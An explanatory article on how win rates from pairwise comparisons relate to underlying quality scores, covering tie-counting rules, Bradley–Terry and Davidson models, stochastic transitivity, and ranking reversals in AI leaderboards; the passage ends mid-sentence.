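# Win rates from pairwise comparisons and the ordering of underlying scores

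## What a win rate measures and what it means to preserve an ordering

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a competitor wins when a judge looks at two things at a time and picks the better one. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone built a theory of measurement on paired comparisons in 1927, and in 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the statistical model behind most of today's AI leaderboards that use such comparisons. Evaluators of language models adopted the method because many tasks, such as drafting a memo or answering an open question, have no answer key. They show a person or another model two responses, ask which is better, count the wins and rank the systems by the count. Readers tend to treat the result as a ranking by quality, but whether it is one depends on how the evaluator set up the comparisons and counted them.

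### Three systems and four prompts

Suppose an evaluator gives the same four prompts to three systems, A, B and C, and each response has a true quality between 0 and 10.

| System | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7.50 | 81.25% |
| B | 7 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6.75 | 56.25% |
| C | 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4.75 | 12.5% |

Each number under a prompt is a *base score*, the underlying measure of quality whose ordering the win rate should reproduce. An *item* is anything with one base score, such as a response or a comment. A *system* is a model or program that produces one output for each prompt. It therefore has many base scores, and ranking systems by score requires first summarising those scores, usually by the mean.

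When the scores are hidden, a *judge*, which can be a person or a model, decides which of two outputs is better. We assume for now that the judge never errs. A beats B on prompts 1 and 3, ties on prompt 2 and loses on prompt 4. The *win rate* is the share of its comparisons that an item or system wins, with ties counted by a stated rule. A's win rate against B is 62.5% if a tie counts as half a win, 50% if it counts as no win, 75% if it counts as a full win and 67% if ties are excluded. The table uses half a win. A also beats C on all four prompts, and B beats C on three of them, so over eight comparisons each, A has 6.5 wins, B has 4.5 and C has 1.

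These figures come from a *round robin*, in which every system meets every other equally often. The *opponent pool*, the set of systems whose comparisons enter a win rate, contains all three here. Many evaluations instead use a *baseline*, one fixed opponent that every system meets. With C as the baseline, A scores 100% and B scores 75%. AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model judges responses to general instructions, uses GPT-4-Turbo as its baseline (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*).

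Comparing every system with a single baseline takes fewer pairings than a full round robin. A round robin among n systems takes n(n−1)/2 pairings, and *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) doubles that number by showing the judge each pair in both orders. For twenty systems, that is 190 pairings per prompt, or 380 with both orders. Using one of the twenty as the baseline takes 19 pairings per prompt, or 38 with both orders.

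### Order and distance

A win rate is *order-preserving* when a higher base score always gives a higher win rate and equal scores give equal win rates. The round robin above meets this definition if each system's score is its mean, because A leads B and B leads C in both of the last two columns. Even with a perfect judge, the two orderings can differ, because the size of each lead affects the mean but not the win rate.

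A stronger requirement would be to preserve gaps as well, so that a two-point difference in score always produced the same difference in win rate. Win rates do not meet this requirement. If C's scores on prompts 1, 2 and 4 drop to zero, its mean falls from 4.75 to 1.50, but no comparison changes its outcome and C's win rate stays at 12.5%. Sood (2026) points out in *From Scores to Signs* that the comparison alone cannot distinguish a narrow win from a large one.

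The same loss occurs with single items. The three responses to prompt 3 have base scores of 8 (A), 6 (C) and 5 (B). If each response gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the totals are 2, 0 and −2. These totals are evenly spaced, although the gaps between the base scores were two points and one point. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) gives the general pattern for N items with no ties, where error-free comparisons produce the totals N−1, N−3 and so on down to −(N−1). The spacing is the same whatever the base scores were, so the distance between a real judge's totals and this even sequence helps to estimate how often the judge errs.

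Some evaluators turn scores into wins. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, grades part of each submission against a pass/fail rubric. The company then converts the results into synthetic head-to-head matches, using a fixed rule instead of a judge to decide each match, so that it can combine them with ratings from real comparisons.

### Items, systems and samples

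Asking whether a win rate preserves the order can mean three different things, and people often confuse them.

The item question is whether the win rate orders single outputs correctly. On prompt 3 it does, because C's response is better than B's and has the higher win rate among the three.

The system question is whether the order still holds when the evaluator averages over prompts. B is the better system by mean score even though it loses to C on prompt 3, so ordering items correctly does not guarantee the correct order of systems. In Sood's notation, Y is 1 when A's response to a random prompt has higher quality than B's, ½ when the two are equal and 0 otherwise. The win rate of A over B is the expected value of Y, while the mean score of A is the expected value of its quality Q. Both are averages over the whole population of prompts the evaluator cares about, so the system question would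 remain even with unlimited data.

The sample question is whether the comparisons collected give the same order as unlimited data would. If the four prompts above were the whole population and the evaluator had sampled only prompts 2 and 4, A would have one tie and one loss against B, so B would rank higher. B also has the higher mean score on those two prompts, 7.5 to 6.5, so the error comes from the sample rather than from the use of win rates.

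Published rankings often contain gaps too small to show which model is better. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a leaderboard for professional work tasks, listed its top three models at 1866, 1857 and 1856, each with a 95% interval of 25 to 27 points either way. If the errors are roughly independent, the ten-point gap between first and third has a standard error of about 19, so the data give little evidence about which of the two is better.

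Leaderboards of plain success rates have the same trouble. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) compares two entries on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software. They solved 79.2% and 78.8% of 500 problems, a difference of two problems. The paper separates the question of which entry solved more of those 500 from the question of which does better when every software repository counts equally. On the second question, it treats neither entry as superior if the interval for the difference includes zero or the gap is two percentage points or less.

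### The Bradley–Terry model

Real judges are inconsistent, so evaluators usually treat the outcome of a comparison as partly a matter of chance. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each competitor i a strength βᵢ and makes the chance that i beats j a logistic function of the difference:

P(i beats j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

With strengths of 2 and 1, the stronger competitor wins with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Strengths of 12 and 11 give the same probability. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), which uses the model to find conference submissions that deserve an extra reviewer, notes that the fitted scores are unique only up to a constant shift, so a leaderboard has to set one competitor's score to an arbitrary value.

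Evaluators fit the model by choosing the strengths that make the observed wins most likely. For the small example, with B fixed at 0 and ties counted as half-wins, the fit gives A a strength of about 0.87 and C about −1.58. Those strengths imply that A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 83% of the time, but the observed rates were 62.5% and 75%. The fit reproduces each system's total wins but not every pairwise result, because one number per system can't capture how particular pairs match up. The model also implies strong stochastic transitivity, meaning that the stronger of two systems does at least as well as the weaker one against every third opponent.

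Elo-style ratings, familiar from chess, use the same formula in other units:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

One unit of β equals about 174 Elo points, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. (Xu and colleagues print the conversion as 400 log₁₀ β. That version is correct if β stands for the positive strength exp(βᵢ), but not for the β in the logistic formula.)

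### Why evaluators compare in pairs

The usual argument for having a judge compare responses, even though scoring each one seems simpler, is that absolute scores are hard to calibrate. One judge may give a response 0.8 where another gives it 0.9, and the meaning of 0.8 can drift between prompts or after an update to the judging model. *Allocate Marginal Reviews* makes this argument but adds that the preferences must be reasonably consistent.

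Sood reanalysed a public set of 480 responses scored by a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, and by a stronger one, GPT-5, whose scores served as the reference. The small model gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the responses, and its scores correlated with the reference at only 0.39. When Sood instead compared which of two responses had the higher score, the small model agreed with the reference in 73.6% of the pairs where its own scores differed. Including its many ties at half credit lowers agreement to 64.1%.

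Sood also compared responses to the same prompt, which is closer to how evaluations run. The small model was right in 22 of the 26 pairs it did not tie, but 18 of those 22 involved a system labelled "unhelpful" that was far worse than its opponent. It was right on four of the other eight pairs, which is no better than chance, though eight pairs are too few to conclude much. These results are decent evidence that a judge's ordering is more reliable than its scores. They do not test whether showing the judge two responses side by side improves the ordering, because Sood derived all of these comparisons from separate scores.

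A win rate cannot show that a system meets a safety threshold or is worth its price, because the average win rate in a round robin with half credit for ties is 50% however good or bad the systems are. Sood makes the same point and would keep absolute scores for these purposes.

### Win rates in use in late 2026

The best-known ranking of this kind is Arena, a public website where visitors see two anonymous responses and vote. Arena's *FAQ* names Bradley–Terry as its rating system, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. In the standings for 16–22 November 2026, reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1520. On the usual Elo scale, a seven-point lead means that the leader would win about 51% of comparisons between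 the two. The models in places seven to ten were all within two points of one another.

OpenAI's GDPval takes the baseline approach, with human work as the baseline. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and in each comparison an expert sees a model's deliverable and a human professional's without knowing which is which. According to the research group Epoch AI, the public leaderboard shows both a win rate and a wins-plus-ties rate. OpenAI does not report a result for every release. In an October article on GPT-6 Astra's test scores, the news site EconoTimes (2026) noted that the company had given no GDPval result for that model. GDPval-AA, the leaderboard with the near-tie at the top, is Artificial Analysis' own version. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its composite Intelligence Index in October and kept AA-Briefcase at 15% of the total, but was still adding new models to the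 GDPval-AA leaderboard in November.

GDPval and GDPval-AA draw on the same collection of tasks but differ in most of the choices that determine whether an ordering is preserved. OpenAI uses human experts as judges, while Artificial Analysis picks one of three language models for each comparison, and each type of judge has its own random errors and biases. GDPval always compares a model with a human professional. GDPval-AA compares it with another model and, after an opening phase of balanced pairings, favours opponents with similar ratings. GDPval-AA counts ties as half-wins, GDPval has its two separate rates, and MPI-SWS's *Model Rankings*, a head-to-head table from a German research institute, leaves ties out. Other choices include how much weight to give each task and each voter in the average, and how many comparisons to collect before publishing a rank.

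## Error-free comparisons, and how ties are counted

In the simplest setting, a judge that never errs compares single items in a round robin, with one comparison per pair. Ranking the items by win rate then gives the same order as ranking them by their underlying scores.

Let sᵢ be the base score of item i, with n items in all. In each comparison the item with the higher score gets 1 point and the other gets 0, while two items with equal scores get ½ each. An item's win rate is its points divided by its n − 1 comparisons.

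If sᵢ > sⱼ, item i earns at least as many points as item j against any third item, because i beats everything that j beats or ties with. When i and j are compared, i gets 1 point and j gets 0. Item i's total is therefore at least one point higher, and its win rate is higher by at least 1/(n − 1). If sᵢ = sⱼ, the two items earn the same points against every third item and ½ each against each other, so their win rates are equal.

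Half credit is not essential here. The argument works for any credit between 0 and 1, as long as both sides of a tie receive the same amount. It also works if the evaluator drops ties and divides wins by wins plus losses, because the item with the higher score has more wins and fewer losses. (If all the items are equal, nothing remains to divide.)

### A published proof with a gap

Park, Li and colleagues (2024) relied on a result of this kind in *VALUESCOPE* to place Reddit comments on scales such as formality and sarcasm. They trained a model to decide which of two comments is more formal instead of asking it for a formality score. GPT-4 labeled 1,250 pairs for training, drawn from 150 to 200 comments per topic. They then used each comment's win rate as its position on the scale.

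Their definition numbers the comments from 1 to n. For i < j, the label βᵢⱼ is 1 if comment j has the higher score and 0 otherwise. The win rate of comment k is

W(k) = [ Σ(i<k) βᵢₖ + Σ(i>k) (1 − βₖᵢ) ] / (n − 1)

In the proof, comments i and j have scores sᵢ ≤ sⱼ. Of the other comments, p score below i, and r score at least as high as i but lower than j. The value of d is 1 if sᵢ < sⱼ and 0 if they are equal. The win rate of i is then p/(n − 1), and the win rate of j is (p + r + d)/(n − 1). Since r and d cannot be negative, j's win rate is at least as high as i's.

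The gap is that "otherwise" includes ties. When two comments have equal scores, βᵢⱼ is 0, and the formula credits the earlier-numbered comment with a full win. If a set contains only two comments and their scores are equal, their win rates are 1 and 0, although the proof assigns 0 to both. In a set of 150 comments, the win rates of 30 equally formal ones would spread over 29/149 of the scale, nearly a fifth, purely because of their numbering.

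The proof also counts comment i twice when the scores differ, once in r and once in d, so with two comments of unequal score, the better one gets a win rate of 2. Removing d corrects this.

Neither slip affects the order of comments with different scores, since the higher one still beats the lower one and everything the lower one beats. Setting βᵢⱼ to ½ for a tie fixes the case of equal scores, because the formula then adds ½ to each side and the proof at the start of this section applies.

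The trained models made errors, however. Measured against human labels, their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 74 to 83 out of 100 across topics. The Reddit scales therefore only approximate the ideal case that the proposition describes.

### The win rate as a rescaled rank

Without ties, an item at rank R, where 1 is best, beats the n − R items below it. Its win rate is therefore

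W = (n − R)/(n − 1) = 1 − (R − 1)/(n − 1)

With half credit the identity also holds for ties, provided that tied items share the average of the ranks they occupy. An item with L others below it, E level with it and H above it has an average rank of H + 1 + E/2. Putting that into the formula gives (L + E/2)/(n − 1), which is its half-credit win rate. Five items with two equal scores show how the rules compare:

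| Score | Rank | Half credit | Wins only | Wins or ties | Ties dropped | Earlier number wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 2.5 | 62.5% | 50% | 75% | 66.7% | 75% |
| 7 | 2.5 | 62.5% | 50% | 75% | 66.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every rule except the last preserves order, but only half credit satisfies the identity in the tied rows. Some evaluations mix conventions. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a study of AI systems that propose research ideas, gives tied entries their average rank but counts a tie as a win for neither side, so readers cannot convert its ranks into win rates.

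Win rates also do not preserve the gaps between scores, because by the identity, the difference between two items' win rates depends only on how many items lie between them. Cheng (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*, proves that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same win rates as scores of 1, 2 and 300.

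This matters for the Reddit scales because Park and colleagues subtract one win rate from another. In their illustration, rewriting "ty!" as "thank you" raises a comment's formality from 0.2 to 0.4, and they compare that increase with the change in predicted upvotes. If the comparisons were error-free, an increase of 0.2 would mean that about a fifth of the other comments fall between the two versions. The same rewrite would therefore produce a larger increase in a set where many comments are about as casual as these two versions than in a set where most are formal.

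One remedy is to publish a second measure. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, reports a half-credit win rate together with a "skill score", which measures how far a model reduces forecasting error relative to a fixed baseline. It notes that win rates don't show how far apart models are and that they change when new models join. When an error-free judge compares single items, a new item can change the win rates of the existing items but not their order. For example, adding an item with a score of 4 to items scoring 1, 2 and 3 changes their win rates from 0%, 50% and 100% to 0%, 33% and 67%.

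### When the tie rule changes the order of systems

When each system has many underlying scores, the rule for counting ties can decide which system ranks higher, even if the judge makes no errors. Suppose A and B are each compared with the same baseline on 100 prompts. A has 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 ties, and B has 48 wins, 22 losses and 30 ties. If a tie counts as half a win, B leads with a win rate of 63% to A's 60%. If ties are dropped, A leads with 75% to B's 69%.

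| Rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 30% | 48% | B |
| Half credit | 60% | 63% | B |
| Ties dropped | 75% | 69% | A |
| Wins or ties | 90% | 78% | A |

If each tie counts as c points, A has 30 + 60c points and B has 48 + 30c. The totals are equal at c = 0.6, so B leads when c is lower and A leads when it is higher.

"Wins only" ranks systems by wins, and "wins or ties" ranks them by fewest losses. Half credit ranks them by wins minus losses (20 for A, 26 for B), and dropping ties ranks them by wins divided by losses (3.0 for A, 2.2 for B). If one system has more wins and fewer losses than the other, all four rules agree. They can disagree only when one system has both more wins and more losses, as B does here, which requires the gap in tie rates to be larger than the gap in wins. Ties therefore don't affect the order if both systems tie equally often.

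Even with a perfect judge, giving half credit for ties can put two systems in the right or wrong order, depending on the sizes of the wins and losses. Here, half credit ranks B above A. If every win and loss against the baseline is by one point, that order is right, because A's mean score is 0.20 above the baseline's and B's is 0.26 above it. If wins are by one point and losses by two, the order is wrong, because A's lead is 0.10 and B's is 0.04.

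A reversal of this kind happened in a 2010 machine translation contest. Annotators ranked five translations of a source sentence, with ties allowed, and the organisers converted each ranking into pairwise comparisons. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the English-to-Czech results in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*. The official measure counted ties as wins, and on it the system CU-BOJAR led PC-TRANS by 65.6% to 62.1%. On wins alone, CU-BOJAR trailed by 45.0% to 49.4%. The order changed because CU-BOJAR tied in 20.6% of its comparisons and PC-TRANS in only 12.7%, and this 7.9-point difference was larger than PC-TRANS's 4.4-point lead in wins.

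The same figures imply that PC-TRANS leads 55.8% to 55.3% when ties count as half a win, and that CU-BOJAR leads 56.7% to 56.6% when ties are dropped. With about 1,500 comparisons per system, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The official lead of 3.5 points therefore came largely from the way the organisers counted ties.

Even a few ties can change a system's rank when win rates are close. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* compares seven AI research agents by their measured results on eight machine learning tasks, so no judge is involved. When results are rounded to three decimals, only 4 of the 168 comparisons are ties. The AI Scientist-v2 won 27 of its 48 comparisons (56.2%), just behind two agents that won 28 (58.3%). It also tied three, while those two agents tied none. Half credit for each tie would give it 28.5 points (59.4%) and move it from fourth place to second.

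### How often comparisons end in ties

Ties are usually far more common than that. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that 20.4% of 1,374,996 votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) were ties. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found roughly 30–40% ties in each of three public datasets from the same platform, covering text chat, search and images. Bojar and colleagues found 16.8% in the translation data.

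Ties are most common when an evaluator derives comparisons from pass/fail results, because two systems tie whenever both pass or both fail. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, measured 74.9% ties across five families of benchmarks, most of them tests of AI agents. Giving credit for partial progress lowered the rate to 49.7%, and also accounting for the speed of that progress lowered it to about 35%. Using only pass/fail results, Diaz found a statistically significant difference in 58.5% of system pairs. The best time-based measure raised that to 78.4%. With every measure, Diaz found no such difference between two sets of runs from the same model.

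Breaking ties by speed changes the base score. In an example from Diaz, system A completes all five tasks, while system B completes four and is faster than A on each of those four. If each tie in success counts as half a win for both systems, A wins 60% to 40%. If speed breaks the ties, B wins 80% to 20%. Both orders are valid, but an evaluator who wants to rank systems by success should not break ties by speed.

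Some ties come from the evaluator's own procedure:

- Shchur and colleagues replace a failed run with the baseline's error, which makes the model tie with the baseline on that task.
- *ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for generating video with sound, can count a comparison as a tie when the judge's preference depends on the order in which it sees the two outputs.
- *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) declares a tie, with half credit to each side, when two algorithms' intervals of one standard deviation either way overlap.

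The overlap rule can reverse an order even among single items. Suppose three algorithms score 0.40 ± 0.10, 0.38 ± 0.01 and 0.32 ± 0.01. The first ties with both of the others because its wide interval overlaps theirs, and the second beats the third. Their win rates are 50%, 75% and 25%, so the algorithm with the highest score comes second. A fixed margin, the same for every pair, could give unequal items the same win rate but could never put the lower-scoring one ahead.

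### Models with a separate outcome for ties

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for a tie, so its users either drop ties or enter each one as half a win and half a loss. Two older extensions give ties a probability of their own. With πᵢ = exp(βᵢ), the positive form of the strength, Davidson's model of 1970 sets

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

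where ν controls how common ties are. If ν = 1 and the strengths are equal, a third of comparisons end in ties. If one competitor is four times as strong, it wins 57%, loses 14% and ties 29%. The Rao–Kupper model of 1967 instead assumes that a judge perceives a noisy difference in strength and declares a tie when that difference is below a threshold. Its formula is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + νπⱼ), with ν ≥ 1

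In both models, a stronger system has more expected wins and fewer expected losses against any given opponent. All four tie rules would therefore agree with enough data, provided that one value of ν fits every pair. Ameli and colleagues found that one value does not fit every pair in the Arena votes, where both models had errors above 10% in predicting ties. Letting ν vary by pair, with a contribution from each competitor, reduced the errors by two orders of magnitude. Some chatbots evidently tie more often than their strength would suggest, and in that case the tie rules can disagree.

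The way ties are handled seems to have a modest effect on actual rankings. Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from 12 models of varying complexity and found that the top places were stable, while lower places varied more. Whether a model allowed for correlations between competitors affected the ranking more than how it handled ties. *ORAV* reports the same order of systems under Davidson, Rao–Kupper and half-credit Bradley–Terry.

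Part of that agreement is guaranteed. Fitting either Davidson's model or half-credit Bradley–Terry by maximum likelihood makes each system's expected points, with half credit for ties, equal to the points it earned. If every pair meets equally often, a stronger system has more expected points in either model, so both must rank systems by their half-credit win rates. The Rao–Kupper result and the *ORAV* runs on uneven sets of comparisons are more informative.

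### What speaks for each rule

Counting a tie as half a win has the strongest formal case. It keeps the average win rate in a round robin at 50%, matches the rank identity, and agrees with the mean score when all margins are the same size. Its weakness is that it assumes a tie is evidence of equal strength. Glickman (2025) points out in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* that chess draws are more likely between stronger players, so rating systems that count a draw as half a win can give unreliable estimates.

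Tang and colleagues make a related objection for chatbots. They went through the votes in order, predicted each outcome from the current ratings, and then updated the ratings either after every vote or only after wins and losses. Ignoring ties in the updates improved prediction by a relative 0.5% to 3.0%, depending on the rating system, even though ties were still among the outcomes to predict. For Elo ratings on the search data, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not help. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but they hardly depended on how close the two models' ratings were.

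This is reasonable evidence that ties carry more information about the question than about the models. But the result on ratings is weaker than it looks, because Davidson's model also predicts that ties fall only slightly, from 33% to 29% in the example above, when one side is four times as strong. The gains in accuracy are also small, and they come from ratings that are updated after each vote, so they do not show that a ranking computed from all the votes at once would be closer to the order of the base scores.

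Bojar and colleagues recommend dropping ties. They argue that "wins or ties" favours systems that resemble other entrants and so tie with them often, while "wins only" favours systems with unusual output. PC-TRANS, a commercial product built on different resources from its rivals, had unusual output. Dropping ties also suits Davidson's model, in which the ratio of wins to losses equals the ratio of strengths whatever the tie rate. However, a system with one win, no losses and 99 ties then scores 100%. On pass/fail benchmarks like those in Diaz, the rule would also discard three quarters of the comparisons.

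"Wins or ties" makes sense when a system only has to match the baseline. GDPval's wins-plus-ties rate, for example, estimates how often a model's work is at least as good as a professional's. "Wins only" makes sense when switching to a new system is expensive and a tie with the current one is no reason to switch. Both are better suited to deciding about one system than to ordering many.

An evaluator can let readers choose how to count ties by publishing the number of wins, losses and ties. *ORAV* prints these counts for every pair of systems beneath the half-credit win rate, so anyone can apply another rule and see whether the order changes.

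## Comparisons with random error: which patterns keep the order

Suppose now that the judge sometimes errs at random. Let pᵢⱼ be the chance that item i beats item j, with half credit for a tie, so that pᵢⱼ + pⱼᵢ = 1. In a round robin of n items with unlimited comparisons, the win rate of item i settles at its average chance against the others:

Wᵢ = [ Σ(k≠i) pᵢₖ ] / (n − 1)

An error-free judge is the special case in which every pᵢⱼ is 1, ½ or 0. With random error, the best item can win most of its comparisons with each rival and still have a lower win rate than one of them. Whether that can happen depends on how the win probabilities for different pairs are related.

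### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Three conditions describe how consistent the win probabilities are with one another. Each starts with a ranking in which the higher of any two items wins at least half of their comparisons. The conditions differ in how often item i must beat item k when i ranks above j and j ranks above k. The last column of the table gives the minimum rate when i beats j 60% of the time and j beats k 70% of the time.

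| Stochastic transitivity | Requirement | Minimum for i against k |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | pᵢₖ ≥ ½ | 50% |
| Moderate | pᵢₖ ≥ the smaller of pᵢⱼ and pⱼₖ | 60% |
| Strong | pᵢₖ ≥ the larger of pᵢⱼ and pⱼₖ | 70% |

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, matches each condition to a model of choice. Under the strong form, the chance that one item beats another depends only on their positions on a single scale. The other two forms also allow some pairs to be harder to compare than others, so the chance depends on the gap in value divided by the pair's difficulty. Under the moderate form, the difficulties must behave like distances, so if i is easy to compare with j and j with k, then i cannot be arbitrarily hard to compare with k. The weak form does not restrict the difficulties in this way.

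The strong form has a second definition, which Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, use: if i ranks above j, then pᵢₖ ≥ pⱼₖ for every third item k. This follows from the requirement in the table:

- If k ranks below both, the table gives pᵢₖ ≥ pⱼₖ directly.
- If k ranks above both, the table gives pₖⱼ ≥ pₖᵢ, and subtracting each side from 1 gives pᵢₖ ≥ pⱼₖ.
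- If k ranks between them, i wins at least half of its comparisons with k, and j wins at most half.

### Why the strong form is sufficient

The difference between two win rates splits into one term for each shared opponent and one for the direct comparison:

(n − 1)(Wᵢ − Wⱼ) = Σ(k≠i,j) (pᵢₖ − pⱼₖ) + (pᵢⱼ − pⱼᵢ)

Suppose the ranking by base score meets the strong form and i has the higher score. No term in the sum is negative, because i does at least as well as j against each k, and the last term, 2pᵢⱼ − 1, is not negative either. Item i's win rate is therefore at least as high as j's, and it is strictly higher if i wins more than half of its comparisons with j or does better than j against any third item. If two items have equal scores and the judge treats them alike, so that pᵢⱼ = ½ and pᵢₖ = pⱼₖ for every k, all the terms are zero and the win rates are equal.

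For example, if A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 75% of the time, the strong form holds. A, B and C then have win rates of 67.5%, 55% and 27.5%, which is the right order.

Comparisons with a third item can separate two items that the judge cannot tell apart. Suppose the judge guesses whenever two scores are close, so that A against B and B against C are both coin flips, but A beats C 90% of the time. The win rates are then 70% for A, 50% for B and 30% for C. A ranks above B because it does better against C, even though comparing A and B directly would never show which is better.

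The proof needs both items to face the same opponents equally often, because otherwise the terms do not pair up. It also needs the ranking in the strong form to be by base score. A judge who always prefers the longer response meets the strong form, but with a ranking by length.

### Models that guarantee the strong form

Many models make the chance of winning an increasing function of the difference in score:

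pᵢⱼ = F(sᵢ − sⱼ), where F is strictly increasing and F(−x) = 1 − F(x)

If sᵢ > sⱼ, then pᵢⱼ > F(0) = ½, and sᵢ − sₖ > sⱼ − sₖ for every k, so pᵢₖ > pⱼₖ. Every such model therefore meets the strong form, and its round-robin win rates preserve the order of the scores. F is the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model and the cumulative normal distribution in the most common version of Thurstone's model.

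Models of this kind follow from a simple account of judging, in which the judge perceives each item's score plus random noise and picks the item that seems better. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the true scores. More noise pulls all the win rates towards 50% but does not change the order of the items.

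The strong form also covers cases that no function of a score difference can describe. Shah and colleagues give the example of a buyer comparing four cars. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8 and car 2 always beats car 4. If the chances depended on score differences, the first two figures would require s₁ − s₂ > s₃ − s₄. Rearranging gives s₁ − s₃ > s₂ − s₄, so car 1 would have to beat car 3 more often than car 2 beats car 4, which is impossible because car 2 always wins. This pattern arises if the buyer always picks a car that is far more fuel-efficient and otherwise goes by comfort. The buyer's choices still meet the strong form, so win rates would order the cars correctly.

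Researchers disagree about how often real comparisons meet the strong form. Shah and colleagues cite several studies of human choice that support it, including a 1997 paper that rejected every formula it tested for F but reported that the strong form "usually survives scrutiny". Language models meet it less often. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports violation rates of 42%, 40% and 12% for three of the models asked which of two US cities had more people.

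### Why the weaker forms are not enough

Suppose that A beats B 51% of the time, A beats C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. The weak form holds with the ranking A, B, C, because each item wins most of its comparisons with any item ranked below it. The moderate form also holds, because A's 51% against C equals the smaller of the other two figures. The strong form fails, because it would require A to beat C at least 99% of the time.

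| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 99% | 74% |
| C | 49% | 1% | – | 25% |

B's win rate is 23 points higher than A's, although A is the better item and beats B more often than not. In the formula for the difference, A gains 0.02 from the direct comparison and loses 0.48 because it does so much worse than B against C. (Si uses a slightly stricter version of the moderate form, which excludes this exact case. Raising A's chance against C to 52% satisfies that version as well, and B still leads by 74% to 51.5%.)

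The best item can rank lower in a larger pool. Suppose A beats each of twenty others 51% of the time, and the judge never errs when comparing those twenty with one another. The best of the twenty has a win rate of 97% and the tenth best has 52%, so A comes eleventh out of 21. A could not come last in a pool of any size, because it wins more than half of its comparisons with every rival, so its win rate stays above the average of 50%.

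The direct comparison also counts for less as the pool grows. If i beats j 60% of the time in a pool of twenty, their direct comparison adds 0.20 to the difference. The other eighteen opponents cancel this if i's win rate against them averages 1.1 percentage points lower than j's. Small departures from the strong form can therefore reverse the order of two items with a clear head-to-head result, if most of the departures go in the same direction.

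The strong form is sufficient but not necessary for win rates to keep the right order. In one of Si's examples, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time, which violates even the moderate form. The win rates of A, B and C are still in the right order, at 75%, 50% and 25%, because A's lead over B and B's lead over C are large enough to outweigh A's poor result against C.

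Reversals also occur in real data. Si reports an experiment on snack foods in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. These figures meet the moderate form but not the strong one. The implied win rates are 72.5% for KitKat, 40.5% for Fruit Snacks and 37% for M&M's, so Fruit Snacks ranks above M&M's despite losing to it head to head.

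Si shows that a mixed population could produce exactly these figures even if nobody ever made an error. In that population, 39% of people like Fruit Snacks best and nobody likes M&M's best. Most people who prefer chocolate to fruit also prefer KitKat to M&M's, so M&M's does badly against KitKat even though it wins a majority against Fruit Snacks. Snacks have no base score that would determine the right order, but the arithmetic would be the same if they did.

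Fitting a Bradley–Terry model does not repair a reversal, because in a round robin it ranks the items by their win rates. In the example with A, B and C, the fitted strengths are 0.78 for A and 1.47 for B, with C's set to 0. The model therefore implies that B beats A about 67% of the time, but the true figure is 49%. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) recounts a general result proved by Siththaranjan and colleagues. If preferences depend on context the model does not observe, and the pairs are drawn uniformly, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranks the alternatives by their average chance of winning rather than by their expected value.

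### How unequal spread causes reversals

The account of judging given above assumed equally noisy perceptions of every item. That is often unrealistic. A judge may read a short factual answer much the same way every time but vary widely in how good a long technical argument seems. Suppose the perceived score of item i follows a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, independently of the others. Then

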